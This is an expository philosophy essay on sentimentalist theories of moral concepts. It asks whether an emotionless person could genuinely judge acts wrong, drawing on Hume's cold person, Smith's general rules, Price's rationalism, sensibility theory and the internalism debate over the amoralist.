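# Sentimentalist theories of moral concepts and the possibility of an affectless moral judge

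## What sentimentalists claim about moral concepts

Moral sentimentalism is a family of views on which morality rests on human emotions and not on reason alone. Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith developed it in eighteenth-century Britain, and philosophers such as Allan Gibbard and Jesse Prinz have since defended versions of it. According to Gert's *Moral sentimentalism* (2015), these views share the idea that the best explanation of evaluative properties or concepts appeals to the emotional and affective nature of human beings. If that is true of the concept WRONG (capitals mark a concept rather than a word), a being without emotions may be unable to think that anything is wrong.

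Suppose a lodger takes the rent money from his landlady's drawer and lets her blame the cleaner. When Ruth hears about it, she is angry with him and says that what he did was wrong. Tomas also says it was wrong. He gives the same reasons as Ruth, the deceit and the harm to the cleaner, and his verdicts match hers on almost any other case. But Tomas has never felt anger, guilt, pity or any other emotion, and he learned what to call wrong by watching what other people condemn. He may think the theft was wrong, as Ruth does. Or he may only be able to predict, very reliably, what people like Ruth would say, without making any moral judgments himself.

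Tomas is an affectless judge, meaning that he gives moral verdicts but lacks the affect that sentimentalists think such verdicts require. "Affect" covers emotions, feelings and moods, and the dispositions to have them.

### Four claims under one name

In *Sentimentalism*, Antti Kauppinen (2012) distinguishes four theses that share the name. Explanatory sentimentalists hold that emotions fundamentally explain people's moral judgments. On this view, for example, Ruth condemns the lodger because his conduct angers her. Judgment sentimentalists hold that a moral judgment either consists in an emotion or a similar attitude, or is a judgment about emotions. Metaphysical sentimentalists address what, if anything, makes moral judgments true, and usually propose that wrong acts are those that cause or merit certain emotional responses. Epistemic sentimentalists hold that emotions are a basic source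 of moral knowledge or justification.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) treats the four claims as logically independent, and some philosophers accept one without another. Christine Tappolet, for instance, is a sentimentalist about concepts but not about facts. She holds that concepts such as ADMIRABLE refer to an emotional response, but that whether someone is admirable does not depend on anyone's responses.

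Judgment sentimentalism matters most for Tomas. If thinking the theft wrong *consists* in being angry about it, then Tomas does not think it wrong, whatever he says. A claim about how people generally form moral judgments allows for exceptions. Kauppinen also states a stronger explanatory thesis, on which emotions are necessary for moral judgment or for the capacity to judge. That would rule Tomas out as a moral judge, but we would still need to know what the emotion contributes that nothing else could. A theory of moral facts does not settle who can think about them. People thought about water long before anyone knew its chemical composition, and even if the wrongness of theft is its tendency to make people angry, it does not follow that only someone capable of anger can think about it. A theory of moral justification does not rule Tomas out either, since an unjustified belief is still a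 belief.

Kauppinen (2022), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, distinguishes judgment sentimentalists who hold that emotions are part of a moral judgment itself from those who hold that emotions are only part of what the judgment is about. If the second view is right, Tomas needs the concept of anger but does not need to feel anger, just as a historian can judge that a crowd was angry without being angry herself. The dispute is then over whether someone who has never been angry can have that concept.

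### Three sentimentalist formulas and a rationalist one

Three theories spell out the claim about judgment:

- Humean: to judge an act wrong is to feel disapproval on considering it, or to report that one does.
- Neo-sentimentalist: to judge an act wrong is to judge that guilt is fitting for the person who did it and anger is fitting for others.
- Constructive: to judge an act wrong is to have a disposition to feel emotions of blame towards acts of that kind.

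The "or" in the Humean formula reflects a dispute about what Hume meant. He wrote that to call an act vicious is to mean that one has "a feeling or sentiment of blame from the contemplation of it". Hume uses "sentiment" for the feeling itself, while Prinz uses it for a lasting disposition to feel certain emotions towards a kind of thing, which is now the more useful sense. Kauppinen finds Hume's remarks ambiguous and possibly contradictory. Some suggest that the judgment is the feeling, but he thinks Hume is, on the whole, easier to read as saying that moral judgments are beliefs about how people's traits and motives make us feel, or would make us feel, from an impartial point of view.

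Whether Tomas can make moral judgments, and whether they can be correct, depends on the reading. If a moral judgment is a feeling, he makes none. If it is a report of one's own disapproval, he can make moral judgments, but he is mistaken whenever he calls something wrong, because he disapproves of nothing. If it is a belief about how impartial people would feel, he can make moral judgments and get them right.

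The self-report reading has a well-known defect, which G. E. Moore pointed out in 1912. If Ruth says the theft was wrong and the lodger's brother says it was not, both may be reporting their own feelings accurately, yet they plainly disagree.

Neo-sentimentalists hold that an evaluative judgment is a judgment about whether an emotion is appropriate. Someone can be ashamed of her accent and think there is nothing shameful about it, so judging a thing shameful must differ from being ashamed of it. Tappolet's *Values and Emotions* (2011) gives the general formula: to judge that something has an evaluative property is to judge that some emotional response to it is appropriate. D'Arms and Jacobson's *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023) likewise insists that the shameful is what makes shame fitting, not whatever happens to elicit it. An emotion is fitting when its object merits it, as danger merits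 fear. Gibbard gives the version for WRONG and adds a proviso for people with an excuse.

Neo-sentimentalists differ over what kind of state this verdict is. For Gibbard, to think that anger makes sense is to accept norms that permit it, and accepting norms is a motivating state, unlike a plain belief. Tappolet favours a descriptive version, on which an emotion is appropriate when it corresponds to the evaluative facts. Tomas would have to accept norms for feelings he will never have on Gibbard's account, while on Tappolet's he would have to hold beliefs about when those feelings would be accurate, which looks much easier for him.

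On Prinz's constructive view, culture shapes people's dispositions to blame, and those dispositions are their moral concepts. When one of these dispositions is triggered, the resulting emotion is the judgment about the case. Ruth's anger at the lodger is therefore her judgment that he did wrong, and the disposition behind it is her concept. According to Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, Prinz argues that moral judgments consist in emotional responses because those responses are necessary and sufficient for moral judgment. That inference needs further support, because having equal sides is necessary and sufficient for a triangle to have equal angles, yet sides are not angles. Prinz's case therefore also rests on the claim that identifying the judgment with the emotion is the simplest explanation of the evidence linking them.

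Rationalists trace morality to the human capacity for reason, often the same capacity that yields knowledge of logic, mathematics or physics. A comparable formula for their view is that to judge an act wrong is to judge that anyone has a reason not to do it, whatever that person wants or feels. This formula readily explains why wrongness does not seem to depend on anyone's feelings, which is harder for sentimentalists to explain. The lodger is still open to the charge of wrongdoing if he has no feelings about landladies, and telling him that most people would be angry seems beside the point. Rationalists can accept that moral judgment and emotion go together, and treat the emotion as a result of the judgment or as an aid to noticing what matters.

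Rationalists also have empirical arguments. Joshua May argued in 2018 that reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious, typically explains moral judgments, because those judgments respond to fine differences such as whether someone did harm intentionally. He also noted that inducing an irrelevant emotion, such as disgust at a foul smell, barely changes people's verdicts. Kauppinen reports that the effect has replicated poorly and may vanish after correcting for publication bias. This weakens the bolder claims about emotion, though perhaps not sentimentalism itself, because sentimentalists are mainly interested in emotions about the act being judged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that sentimentalists can readily explain why people condemn the very things that already anger or distress them, whereas rationalists have to treat the match as a coincidence.

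If the rationalists are right, Tomas may have everything he needs to think the thought, which requires him to understand deceit, harm and reasons for action. It is fair to ask whether he can understand harm without ever having suffered, but that question is about the concept HARM before it is about the concept WRONG.

### Having a concept

Possessing a concept means being able to think thoughts that contain it, which takes more than sorting things as the concept's users do. A vending machine, for example, separates genuine coins from fakes by weight and diameter but has no thoughts about money.

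A person can possess a concept without fully understanding it. A woman whose solicitor tells her that her loan is "subordinated" may have only a rough idea of what that means. She can still believe that the loan is subordinated, worry about it and ask her bank whether it is true, because she relies on people who understand the term fully. This is deferential possession, and much of what anyone knows about law, medicine or physics involves it. A thinker with full possession can apply the concept and see what follows from it using only their own understanding.

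Deferential possession differs from what philosophers call an inverted-commas judgment, in which "wrong" only reports what other people call wrong. The borrower can wonder whether her solicitor is mistaken, because her thought is about the loan. But if Tomas's "wrong" means only "what people around here condemn", he cannot wonder whether they are all mistaken about theft being wrong, because the word would refer only to their condemnation.

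Whether full possession of WRONG requires feeling depends partly on what makes a concept the concept it is. Christopher Peacocke holds that the conditions for possessing a concept make it the concept it is, as Jerry Fodor explains in the London Review of Books essay *Unpacking a dog*. Fodor contrasts this with the project of explaining how concepts represent things. On Peacocke's approach, if nobody can fully possess WRONG without certain feelings, that requirement is part of what WRONG is. If instead a concept is the concept it is because of what it represents, Tomas might have WRONG as long as some state of his mind stands in the right relation to wrong acts. His lack of feeling would then be a fact about him, not about the concept.

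Oliver-Skuse (2020), in *Not quite neo-sentimentalism*, uses Peacocke's approach to develop a more cautious position. He argues that possessing some evaluative concepts requires being rationally compelled to form evaluative beliefs in response to certain emotions, though he denies that evaluative concepts are identical to affective ones. For example, someone frightened by a dog, with no reason to distrust her fear, would have to conclude that the dog is dangerous. It is unclear how this condition applies to Tomas, who never has the emotions. One could argue either that he meets it trivially, because the demand never arises for him, or that he fails it.

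### Three degrees of affectlessness

"Feels nothing" can describe very different people. The mildest case is someone who feels nothing at the moment of judging. A magistrate who has dealt with shoplifters for twenty years may judge that the fortieth of the month did something wrong without feeling any anger. Nearly everyone judges this way some of the time. If a moral judgment has to be a present feeling, she makes none, which is hard to believe. A theory that requires only a disposition to feel can more easily accommodate her, since she may still have the disposition when she isn't feeling anything. But Prinz identifies the particular judgment with an emotion, so he still has to explain her case. Adam Smith's explanation was that people make most of their moral judgments by applying general rules, which they formed from their emotional responses to earlier cases.

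A more serious case is someone who has lost the disposition. The magistrate might fall ill and become unable to feel anger or guilt, yet keep her memories and her rules, both of which once moved her. Sophie de Grouchy observed in 1798 that people obey their general moral sentiments without thinking back to how those sentiments formed. If the rules can persist without the feelings that produced them, the magistrate may still have her concept of wrongness, but she has lost it if the concept is simply the disposition.

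Tomas never had the disposition, so his rules can't summarize feelings he once had. The only emotional responses behind them are other people's. Real cases may also be more mixed than any of these. For example, someone might lack pity but still feel anger.

### Judgment and motivation

Many sentimentalists accept motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong thereby has at least some motivation to avoid it, though other motives may outweigh it. If Ruth thinks it wrong to keep the extra change a cashier has handed her, internalists expect her to feel some pull towards giving it back, even if she keeps it. Hume argued against rationalism from the influence of morality on action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the modern version of his argument in three steps. First, moral judgments are intrinsically motivating, at least to some degree. Second,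 beliefs alone do not motivate; motivation requires a state such as a desire, which aims to change the world rather than describe it. Therefore, moral judgments consist at least partly of states that are not beliefs.

A further reason to accept the first step is that, as Blackburn and Gibbard both note, any evolutionary benefit of moral thought depends on its effect on behaviour. A species whose members classified thefts correctly but kept stealing would have gained little from the classification.

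Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that moral judgment involves some motivating state, which could be a desire or a plan. Many philosophers count these among the "sentiments", but they are not feelings, and a being with no affect might have them. Tomas could have a settled policy of not stealing and of discouraging others from it, and act on it more steadily than Ruth does. To show that moral judgment requires emotion, the argument needs an extra premise, either that nothing without affect can have aims of its own or that only emotional motivation makes a judgment a moral one. Gibbard's later theory does involve emotion, since it treats moral judgments as plans to feel guilt and anger in certain situations, and Tomas can hardly plan to feel emotions he is incapable of.

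Externalists reject the first step because they think someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it. Internalists usually reply that such a person uses "wrong" only in inverted commas. That is surely right in some cases, but internalists need evidence for it apart from the lack of motivation, or they are assuming what they set out to show. Some rationalists are internalists too. One of them, Michael Smith, argues that people are more coherent, and so more rational, when they are moved to do what they believe an ideally rational and informed adviser would want them to do.

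Kauppinen distinguishes an act's *seeming* wrong from the judgment that it is wrong. In his view, the seeming is typically emotional and motivates, whereas the judgment is a belief about what the standards of an ideal subject would permit. Huckleberry Finn, for example, believes he ought to reveal where the runaway slave Jim is, but doing so seems wrong to him. On this view, Tomas might believe that the theft was wrong without its ever having seemed wrong to him. Kauppinen adds that such beliefs do affect motivation and deliberation in fully competent moral agents, so Tomas would not be a fully competent moral agent if he were entirely unmoved, though he might still have the belief.

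## Hume on the person who feels nothing for others

In *Why Utility pleases*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), Hume considered a person rather like Tomas. This person has what Hume called a "cold insensibility" and is unaffected by other people's happiness or misery. Hume concluded that he must be equally indifferent to virtue and vice.

Hume's word "indifferent" could mean that a person who feels nothing for others recognizes a fraud as vicious and does not care, or that he sees nothing vicious in it. Hume seems to have meant both. He added that nobody is so indifferent to others as to "perceive no distinctions of moral good and evil", which implies that a person who was that indifferent would perceive none.

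Hume did not expect to meet anyone who felt nothing for others. He thought even a very selfish man out walking would rather tread on the pavement than on a stranger's gouty toes. In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, part of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he had written that only disease or madness might destroy a person's moral feelings. Unlike Tomas, who has no emotions at all, the cold person may still fear for his own safety and be furious when someone robs him.

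Hume contrasted the person who feels nothing for others with a creature of pure malice, one that would enjoy cruelty and dislike kindness. If the emperor Nero had been cruel for cruelty's sake, Hume reasoned, he must have approved of his henchman Tigellinus more than of his advisers Seneca and Burrus. Such a creature could still tell kind acts from cruel ones by how it felt about them, which the person without feeling could not do.

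### How a missing feeling could mean a missing idea

Hume's word for what philosophers now call a concept is "idea". His other works supply an argument that the cold person would not even have the idea of vice:

1. Every simple idea copies an impression that the thinker has had.
2. No relation or matter of fact in a vicious act gives us the impression that our idea of vice copies.
3. What does give us that impression is the disapproval we feel when we consider the act.
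4. So someone who has never felt disapproval has no idea of vice.

Philosophers call the opening premise the copy principle. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume defined impressions as the lively perceptions people have when they see, hear, love, hate or desire something, and ideas as the fainter perceptions they have when they think about those experiences. A man in a rage has an impression of anger, while a man who is only thinking about anger has an idea of it. People can also combine simple ideas into complex ideas of things they have never encountered, such as Hume's golden mountain and virtuous horse. We know the shape of a horse from seeing horses, and we can conceive of virtue "from our own feeling". Someone who had never had that feeling could still imagine the horse but could not conceive of its virtue.

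Hume gave two arguments for the principle. First, he challenged anyone who doubted it to produce an idea that copies no impression. Second, he argued that people who lack a sense also lack the ideas that go with it. A blind man has no idea of colours, and someone who has never tasted wine has no idea of its taste.

Hume was more cautious when he extended this second argument to emotions. He admitted that there are few or no examples of people wholly incapable of a human passion, and claimed only that something similar happens "in a less degree". A selfish person, he wrote, cannot *easily* conceive of great friendship and generosity. This claim is much weaker than the one about the blind man. It suggests that the cold person would have a poor idea of vice, but the argument works only if he has none.

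### The sapling and the murder

Rationalists of Hume's time held that some actions are fit and others unfit in themselves, and that any rational being can see which are which. Hume replied in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* that the understanding can only compare ideas and infer matters of fact. If it could discover vice by itself, vice would have to be either a relation or a matter of fact.

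Hume used the example of an oak to show that vice is not a relation. The oak drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops the oak and kills it. The oak caused the sapling to exist and the sapling caused the oak to die, so the relations are the same as when a child murders a parent. Yet nobody thinks the sapling has done anything wrong. Hume concluded that noticing these relations is different from noticing the vice.

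The obvious objection is that the sapling, unlike the child, did not choose to kill its parent oak. Hume answered that the child's choice is only the cause of the killing, and that a different cause can produce the same relations. This answer is not very convincing, because a child who murders a parent knows who the victim is and intends the victim to die, and no sapling stands in that relation to an oak. Hume challenged anyone who believed in a special moral relation to specify one that holds only between something in the mind and something outside it. Intending another person's death appears to meet that requirement.

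Hume thought incest was a closer parallel, because animals have appetites and wills and can stand in the same family relations as people. Yet nobody blames animals for incest. If the rationalist says that animals lack the reason to see that incest is wrong, he must admit that it was wrong before anyone saw that it was, and then it is wrong for animals too. A rationalist can resist this as well. Reason may affect what an agent is doing, not only what he can perceive, since a man who sleeps with a woman he knows is his sister disregards a fact that a dog never knew.

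Hume used the example of a wilful murder to argue that vice is not a matter of fact. He wrote that however you examine the murder, you will find only "certain passions, motives, volitions and thoughts". You will not find the vice until you look into yourself and find a feeling of disapproval towards the murder. In this respect he compared vice to colours and sounds, which the science of his day located in the mind. His argument works by elimination, so it depends on his list of what can be found in the murder being complete. A rationalist will say that he left out the murder's wrongness.

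### From a moral sense to sympathy

Hume inherited from Francis Hutcheson the view that people detect vice by feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hutcheson defined a sense as a disposition of the mind to receive ideas from objects independently of the will. He thought there were many more senses than the familiar five. One is the moral sense, which gives us agreeable or disagreeable ideas of actions when we observe them, before we consider whether we stand to gain or lose. Hutcheson thought this sense was innate but the moral ideas it produces were not, and he pointed to the feelings small children show when they begin to respond to what people do.

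Hutcheson treated the moral sense as basic, but Hume wanted to explain it. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he traced moral feeling to sympathy, the passing of feelings from one person to another. He compared people to strings wound to the same tension, so that when one moves the others move with it. He wrote that if he were present at a terrible operation, the laying out of the instruments and the heating of the irons would be enough to fill him with pity and terror. On this account, we disapprove of cruelty because we share the distress it causes.

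Hume expected someone unmoved by misery to be unmoved by vice too, because on his theory moral disapproval can arise only from sympathy. Hutcheson's theory treats the moral sense as a separate faculty, so it seems to leave room for a person who feels no pity and yet finds cruelty disagreeable to contemplate.

### The missing shade of blue

Hume himself raised a counterexample to the copy principle. He imagined a man who has seen every colour except one shade of blue. Someone lays out all the other shades of blue from darkest to lightest, and the man notices a gap where the missing one belongs. Hume thought the man could then form the idea of that shade from his imagination alone. He admitted that this was an exception to the principle but considered it too unusual to justify giving up the principle.

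The man can fill the gap because he has seen the shades on either side. Tomas has no emotions to work from, so the exception does not help him. It might help the cold person, who has been angry when someone cheated *him*. To form the idea of moral disapproval, he would have to imagine a similar feeling that did not depend on his own losses.

The size of that step depends on what moral disapproval is like. Hume described it as a particular kind of displeasure, which arises only when we consider someone's character without reference to our own interests. He thought it was distinct from private hostility, though people often confuse the two. If they are as different as a colour and a sound, the cold person will not be able to imagine disapproval from their experience of hostility. But if disapproval is much the same anger felt on someone else's behalf, they might be able to. Hume's account of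 sympathy makes the second possibility quite plausible, and so weakens his case that the cold person could have no idea of vice.

Hume also argued that people could not learn moral ideas entirely from others. He was replying to the theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* attributes to Bernard Mandeville, that scheming politicians invented virtue and vice to make people easier to manage. Hume answered that if nature had given people no moral feelings, politicians could never have made words such as "honourable" and "shameful" intelligible to them. This is persuasive about a population in which nobody has the feelings, but Tomas learned the words from people who do have them. He can at least think about whatever Ruth feels towards the lodger, just as a man who has never had a migraine can think about his sister's.

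### Verdicts without matching feelings

Hume raised an objection to his own theory. If disapproval comes from sympathy, it should vary as sympathy does. People sympathize more with their neighbours than with strangers, and more with the living than with the long dead, yet they approve of the same qualities equally in China and in England.

Hume answered that people learn to judge from what he called "steady and general points of view". When we assess someone's character, we set aside how near he is to us and whether we gain from what he does, and consider how he affects the people who deal with him. Hume admitted that a faithful servant may arouse more affection in him than Marcus Brutus, the Roman statesman he knew only from history. He did not conclude that the servant was the better man, because he knew that Brutus would arouse more admiration if he were equally close. We correct for distance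 in the same way when we see a faraway house and don't take it to be as small as it looks.

People need such a standard to talk to each other. If everyone praised and blamed from their own position, they would constantly contradict one another, and each would contradict what they had said before their circumstances changed.

Our feelings do not always change when we correct our moral judgments. Hume wrote that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least our language "where the sentiments are more stubborn". In the second *Enquiry* he accepted that our feelings do not entirely follow the general standard, but he thought the standard was still good enough for conversation, sermons, plays and teaching. A generous act in an old history book may not move us. Hume compared such an act to a fixed star, which we know by reason to be as bright as the sun but which gives us no light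 or heat.

So ordinary people give some verdicts without a matching feeling, and the cold person could presumably do the same. He could work out how a man's dishonesty affects those around him, ignore his own interests, and blame the man in proportion to the damage. If Ruth's unfelt verdict on an ancient tyrant is a moral judgment, Hume needs to explain why the cold person's verdict is not.

### A feeling or a forecast

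Hume has an explanation if the judgment is the feeling. He wrote in the *Treatise* that "the very feeling constitutes our praise or admiration," and he denied that we *infer* that a character is virtuous from the fact that it pleases us. On this reading, the cold person makes no moral judgments, however sensible his verdicts sound. Ruth's verdict on the tyrant can still be a judgment, because she may disapprove of him faintly without noticing. Hume thought that moral feelings are often so gentle that people mistake them for ideas. But faint feelings cannot account for every case. When Ruth corrects only her language, her feelings do not change, yet she would defend the corrected verdict as her considered opinion.

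On the alternative reading, which Kauppinen finds easier to reconcile with Hume's text as a whole, the judgment is a belief about what people would feel. The best evidence is Hume's remark that we blame a crime in a history book as much as one committed nearby last week. He explained that this means we know "from reflection" that the old crime would arouse equally strong disapproval if it were as close.

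Someone with no feelings for others could apparently have that belief. Suppose the cold person has read thousands of trial reports and can predict very accurately how people would react to an act if they saw it up close and had nothing to gain from it. He reads about a harbour master who took bribes to certify leaking boats, and concludes that such people would be outraged. On the belief reading, he has judged the harbour master vicious, and he is right. He can also do more than use "vicious" in inverted commas. If the whole town admired the harbour master because the bribes paid for its church, he could say that the town was mistaken because it had judged from its own interest.

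The copy principle might still exclude him. To believe that people would disapprove, he needs an idea of disapproval, and under the principle he can have that idea only if he has felt disapproval. The belief reading therefore rules him out only if the principle holds strictly for emotions, a claim Hume hedged.

Hume's own argument against the rationalists gives another reason to doubt that the prediction is a moral judgment. It implies that a mere belief about what people would feel could not move anyone to act, as moral judgments do. The cold person could predict outrage at bribery and then take a bribe himself without any sense of conflict. Hume might reply that in most people the belief comes with a feeling that moves them. But then the motivation comes from the feeling, and Hume claimed that it comes from the judgment.

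In the second *Enquiry*, Hume also remarks that someone who calls another man vicious expresses sentiments in which he expects his whole audience to join (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The cold person has no such sentiments to express. He can tell an audience how they would feel about the harbour master, but he is not asking them to feel it with him. This suggests that he tracks morality as an outsider, though he tracks a corrected standard and not just local opinion.

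### Smith's general rules

Adam Smith, a friend of Hume's, could explain unfelt moral judgments without treating them as predictions, because he thought people mostly judge by general rules. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he described how such a rule forms. A man who sees a murder for the first time, and hears the victim reproach the trusted friend who attacked him, is horrified without needing a rule against killing the innocent. He forms the rule later, when he finds that all acts of that kind horrify him. He can then apply the rule without feeling the horror again.

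Smith thought that moral rules could make up for weak feelings. A man who has received great kindness may feel very little gratitude because of his temperament. If he was well brought up, he will still treat his benefactor with respect and repay the kindness when he can, because he accepts a rule about how to treat people who have helped him. Smith ranked such a person a little below the very best, because he will miss chances to be kind that a grateful man would notice. But Smith doubted that most people could behave decently for long without such rules.

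The cold person could adopt the same rules, but they would be based on other people's responses. This makes no practical difference in familiar cases, but it matters when a rule gives no clear answer. Suppose Ruth accepts a rule against lying, and a dying woman whose son was killed that morning asks her whether he is safe. Ruth can imagine herself in the woman's place, as Smith thought moral judges do, and consider how an impartial observer would feel about each answer. The cold person cannot consult his own responses, so he has to ask Ruth or predict what she would say.

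The theory in Kauppinen's *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem* (2009) bears on whether this dependence disqualifies the person who feels nothing for others. Following Hume and Smith, Kauppinen proposes that an attitude is moral only if it *characteristically* results from imagining, without bias, how those affected by an act would react to it. The word "characteristically" allows for hasty verdicts and cold ones. Kauppinen acknowledges that some people seem to make only cold moral judgments, and he regards such judgments as parasitic on those that people reach through sympathy.

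That account fits the magistrate who has stopped being angry at shoplifters well, but it is harder to apply to someone who was never angry on anybody's behalf. In the theory Kauppinen defends, a moral judgment is an attitude of disapproval, not a belief about one. The cold person has the rule and knows where it came from, but that does not show that he disapproves of anything. To count him as a moral judge, the theory would have to allow that disapproval can be nothing more than a settled policy of opposing certain acts.

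### Price's reply and the argument from motivation

Richard Price, a Welsh minister and philosopher, rejected the copy principle itself. In *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758), directed mainly against Hutcheson, he argued that the understanding is a source of new simple ideas. Our senses show us one event after another, or two lines, but Price thought we get the ideas of cause and equality by understanding what we perceive. He thought we get the ideas of right and wrong in the same way. In his view, these ideas are simple, so nobody can define them in other terms, but someone who understands what a murder is can see that it is wrong.

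Price thought people's feelings about right and wrong were effects of seeing that an act is right or wrong. Similarly, a mathematician may be delighted to discover a theorem, but the delight is distinct from the theorem. On this view, the cold person could fully understand that murder is wrong and lack only the distress that usually follows.

Hume tested suspicious terms by asking what impression the supposed idea came from. This test does not work against Price, because it assumes that every idea copies an impression, which Price denied. Hume's better answer is the argument from motivation, which he had already published against earlier rationalists such as Samuel Clarke. It holds that moral judgments move people to act, and that reason alone cannot.

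The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Hume thought reason alone could not move someone who feels nothing for others to help them. Demonstrative reasoning, as in mathematics, concerns relations between ideas and affects what we do only when we already have some purpose. We can use reasoning about causes to get what we want or avoid what we dislike, but knowing that one thing causes another does not concern us if we are indifferent to both. If someone knows that leaking boats will drown their crews but doesn't care whether the crews drown, the knowledge gives him no reason to warn them unless he wants something else, such as a reward.

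Hume added a demand that applies to Price's theory as much as to Clarke's. He wrote that it is one thing to know virtue and "another to conform the will to it". Anyone who thinks that morality binds every rational being must therefore show that perceiving right and wrong necessarily moves every well-disposed mind. Hume thought that nobody could show this, because we learn what causes what only from experience. Price answered that no such proof is needed, because to see that one ought to do something is already to have a motive to do it. He found it inconceivable that a rational being could see this and be wholly unmoved.

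Price and Hume therefore agree about a cold person whose moral verdicts never influence what he does. Price would say that he has not really seen that anything is wrong, and Hume that he has not felt it. They disagree about a cold person who feels nothing for the crews but warns them anyway, against his own interest, because he thinks he ought to. Price can accept that description as it stands. Hume would have to say that some passion moves the man after all, perhaps one so calm that he mistakes it for reason. If we cannot detect calm passions apart from the actions they are supposed to explain, this reply is hard to refute, but it also gives a rationalist little reason to change his mind.

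## A blind person who uses colour words

Hume compared vice to colours because he thought that both exist in the mind and not in the things we look at. In the 1980s, John McDowell and David Wiggins used the same comparison to argue for nearly the opposite view. In "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985), McDowell observed that nobody can explain what redness is without mentioning how red things look, yet tomatoes really are red. He thought values could be real in much the same way. Wiggins defended a similar position in "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987), and philosophers call both views sensibility theory.

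If values are like colours, then Tomas, who has no emotions, is like someone blind from birth. Such people use colour words, often correctly. If they have colour concepts, Tomas may have the concept WRONG, and if they don't, he may lack it.

### Causing a response and meriting it

A thing has a response-dependent property by causing or meriting a response in some class of subjects. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) gives a simple scheme on which redness or wrongness is a disposition to produce a certain response in certain beings under certain conditions. For redness, the response is a visual experience, the beings are people with normal sight, and the conditions are something like daylight. For wrongness, the response is disapproval.

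McDowell thought that a scheme of this kind worked for colours but not for values. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that we conceive of a value as "not merely such as to elicit the appropriate 'attitude'" but such as to merit it. Suppose a false rumour makes a whole town furious with a baker. The baker elicits everyone's anger but doesn't merit it. A similar mistake about a tomato's colour isn't possible, because a tomato that looks red to everyone with normal sight in ordinary daylight is red. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, accordingly describes McDowell's moral qualities as dispositions to elicit *merited* responses in appropriate agents.

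People can also give reasons for being angry, but not for seeing red. Ruth is angry with the lodger because he let the cleaner take the blame, and she would stop being angry if she found out that he hadn't. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, argues on similar grounds that finding something morally desirable is not a response in the sense that seeing a colour is.

McDowell returned to the comparison two decades later in *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006), where he argued that possible worlds in which people cannot recognize values do not threaten the reality of values. Human eyes' sensitivity to differences in wavelength is also contingent, and nobody concludes from this that colours are unreal. He allowed that a person could be "blind to values", and he thought it crazy to expect the values around such a person to affect what she wants.

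So the lodger's theft was wrong whether or not Tomas can see that it was, and when Tomas says "That was wrong", his words are true. But they could be true without expressing a judgment of his own, just as a child who recites "E equals m c squared" says something true without understanding it.

### The charge of circularity

Sensibility theorists hold that an act is wrong if and only if it merits a certain response. Critics object that this is circular, because "merits" is itself an evaluative word. The circularity becomes more direct when we specify the response. It has to be the anger we feel at something that strikes us as wrong, because people also get angry at things they don't consider wrong, such as a broken printer.

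McDowell and Wiggins admitted the circularity but denied that it was a defect, because they were not trying to define value in other terms. The claim that red things are those that look red to normal people in normal light is also circular, but it is still informative because it connects colour to sight in a way that shape is not connected to sight. McDowell called a value and the response to it "siblings", meaning that neither comes first. Wiggins argued that we cannot pick out the response without mentioning the property. Amusement, for instance, is the response people have to what they find funny, and a description of laughter and bodily sensations would leave that out.

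This is a good defence of the theory, but it makes things harder for Tomas. If someone could define "wrong" without using evaluative words, Tomas could learn the definition and apply it. He can't do that with a circular account, because he would need to know the right kind of anger to grasp what wrongness is, and would need to grasp what wrongness is to know which anger is the right kind.

Children, however, start outside the same circle and get in. On Wiggins's account, responses and properties develop together. People begin with crude reactions and crude groupings of the things they react to, and they refine both by criticizing one another's reactions. A small child laughs at almost anything and later learns what is worth laughing at. Hume's cold person could start from his anger at people who cheat him, but Tomas has no reactions to refine. He can still criticize other people's reactions.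 If Ruth is angry with the lodger's brother for defending the lodger, Tomas can point out that the brother had heard only the lodger's side, and she may decide her anger was undeserved.

### Smith's blind colour-user and Brink's amoralist

Michael Smith used the example of a blind person to defend motivational internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith explains in *The Refined Moral Problem* that the title refers to three claims that seem inconsistent: moral judgments express beliefs about an objective matter of fact; someone who judges an act right is motivated to do it, other things being equal; and motivation requires both a desire and a belief, which are separate states. Smith wanted to show that the three were compatible, so he had to deal with the amoralist, who seems to make sincere moral judgments without caring about them.

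David Brink argued in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that amoralists are conceivable and that internalists are wrong to rule them out. Lenman, in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, calls the book the most significant recent defence of externalism. Brink thought internalists could not dismiss the amoralist as someone who uses "wrong" in inverted commas, because an amoralist may hold moral opinions that differ from conventional ones and be unmoved by those too.

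In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, Bromwich retells a later example from Sigrun Svavarsdóttir. Virginia has risked her social position to help a victim of political persecution. She asks Patrick to help another victim, which would require almost no sacrifice from him. Patrick readily agrees that he has a moral obligation to help, but says he can't be bothered and shows no regret afterwards.

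Smith replied to Brink by imagining a person who is blind from birth but has a device that lets her feel, through her skin, how surfaces reflect light. She calls ripe strawberries red and unripe ones green, and she is as reliable as anyone with normal sight. Some philosophers think this is enough for her to have mastered colour words, because the colours of things explain what she says about them. Others think mastery also requires the capacity to have the right visual experiences. They can admit that she never makes a mistake and still deny that she is judging colours.

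Smith thought internalists could treat the amoralist in the same way. Bromwich quotes him as saying that, at best, amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail." If using colour words accurately doesn't settle whether the blind woman judges colours, then Brink cannot prove that his amoralist makes moral judgments by stipulating that the amoralist uses "wrong" accurately.

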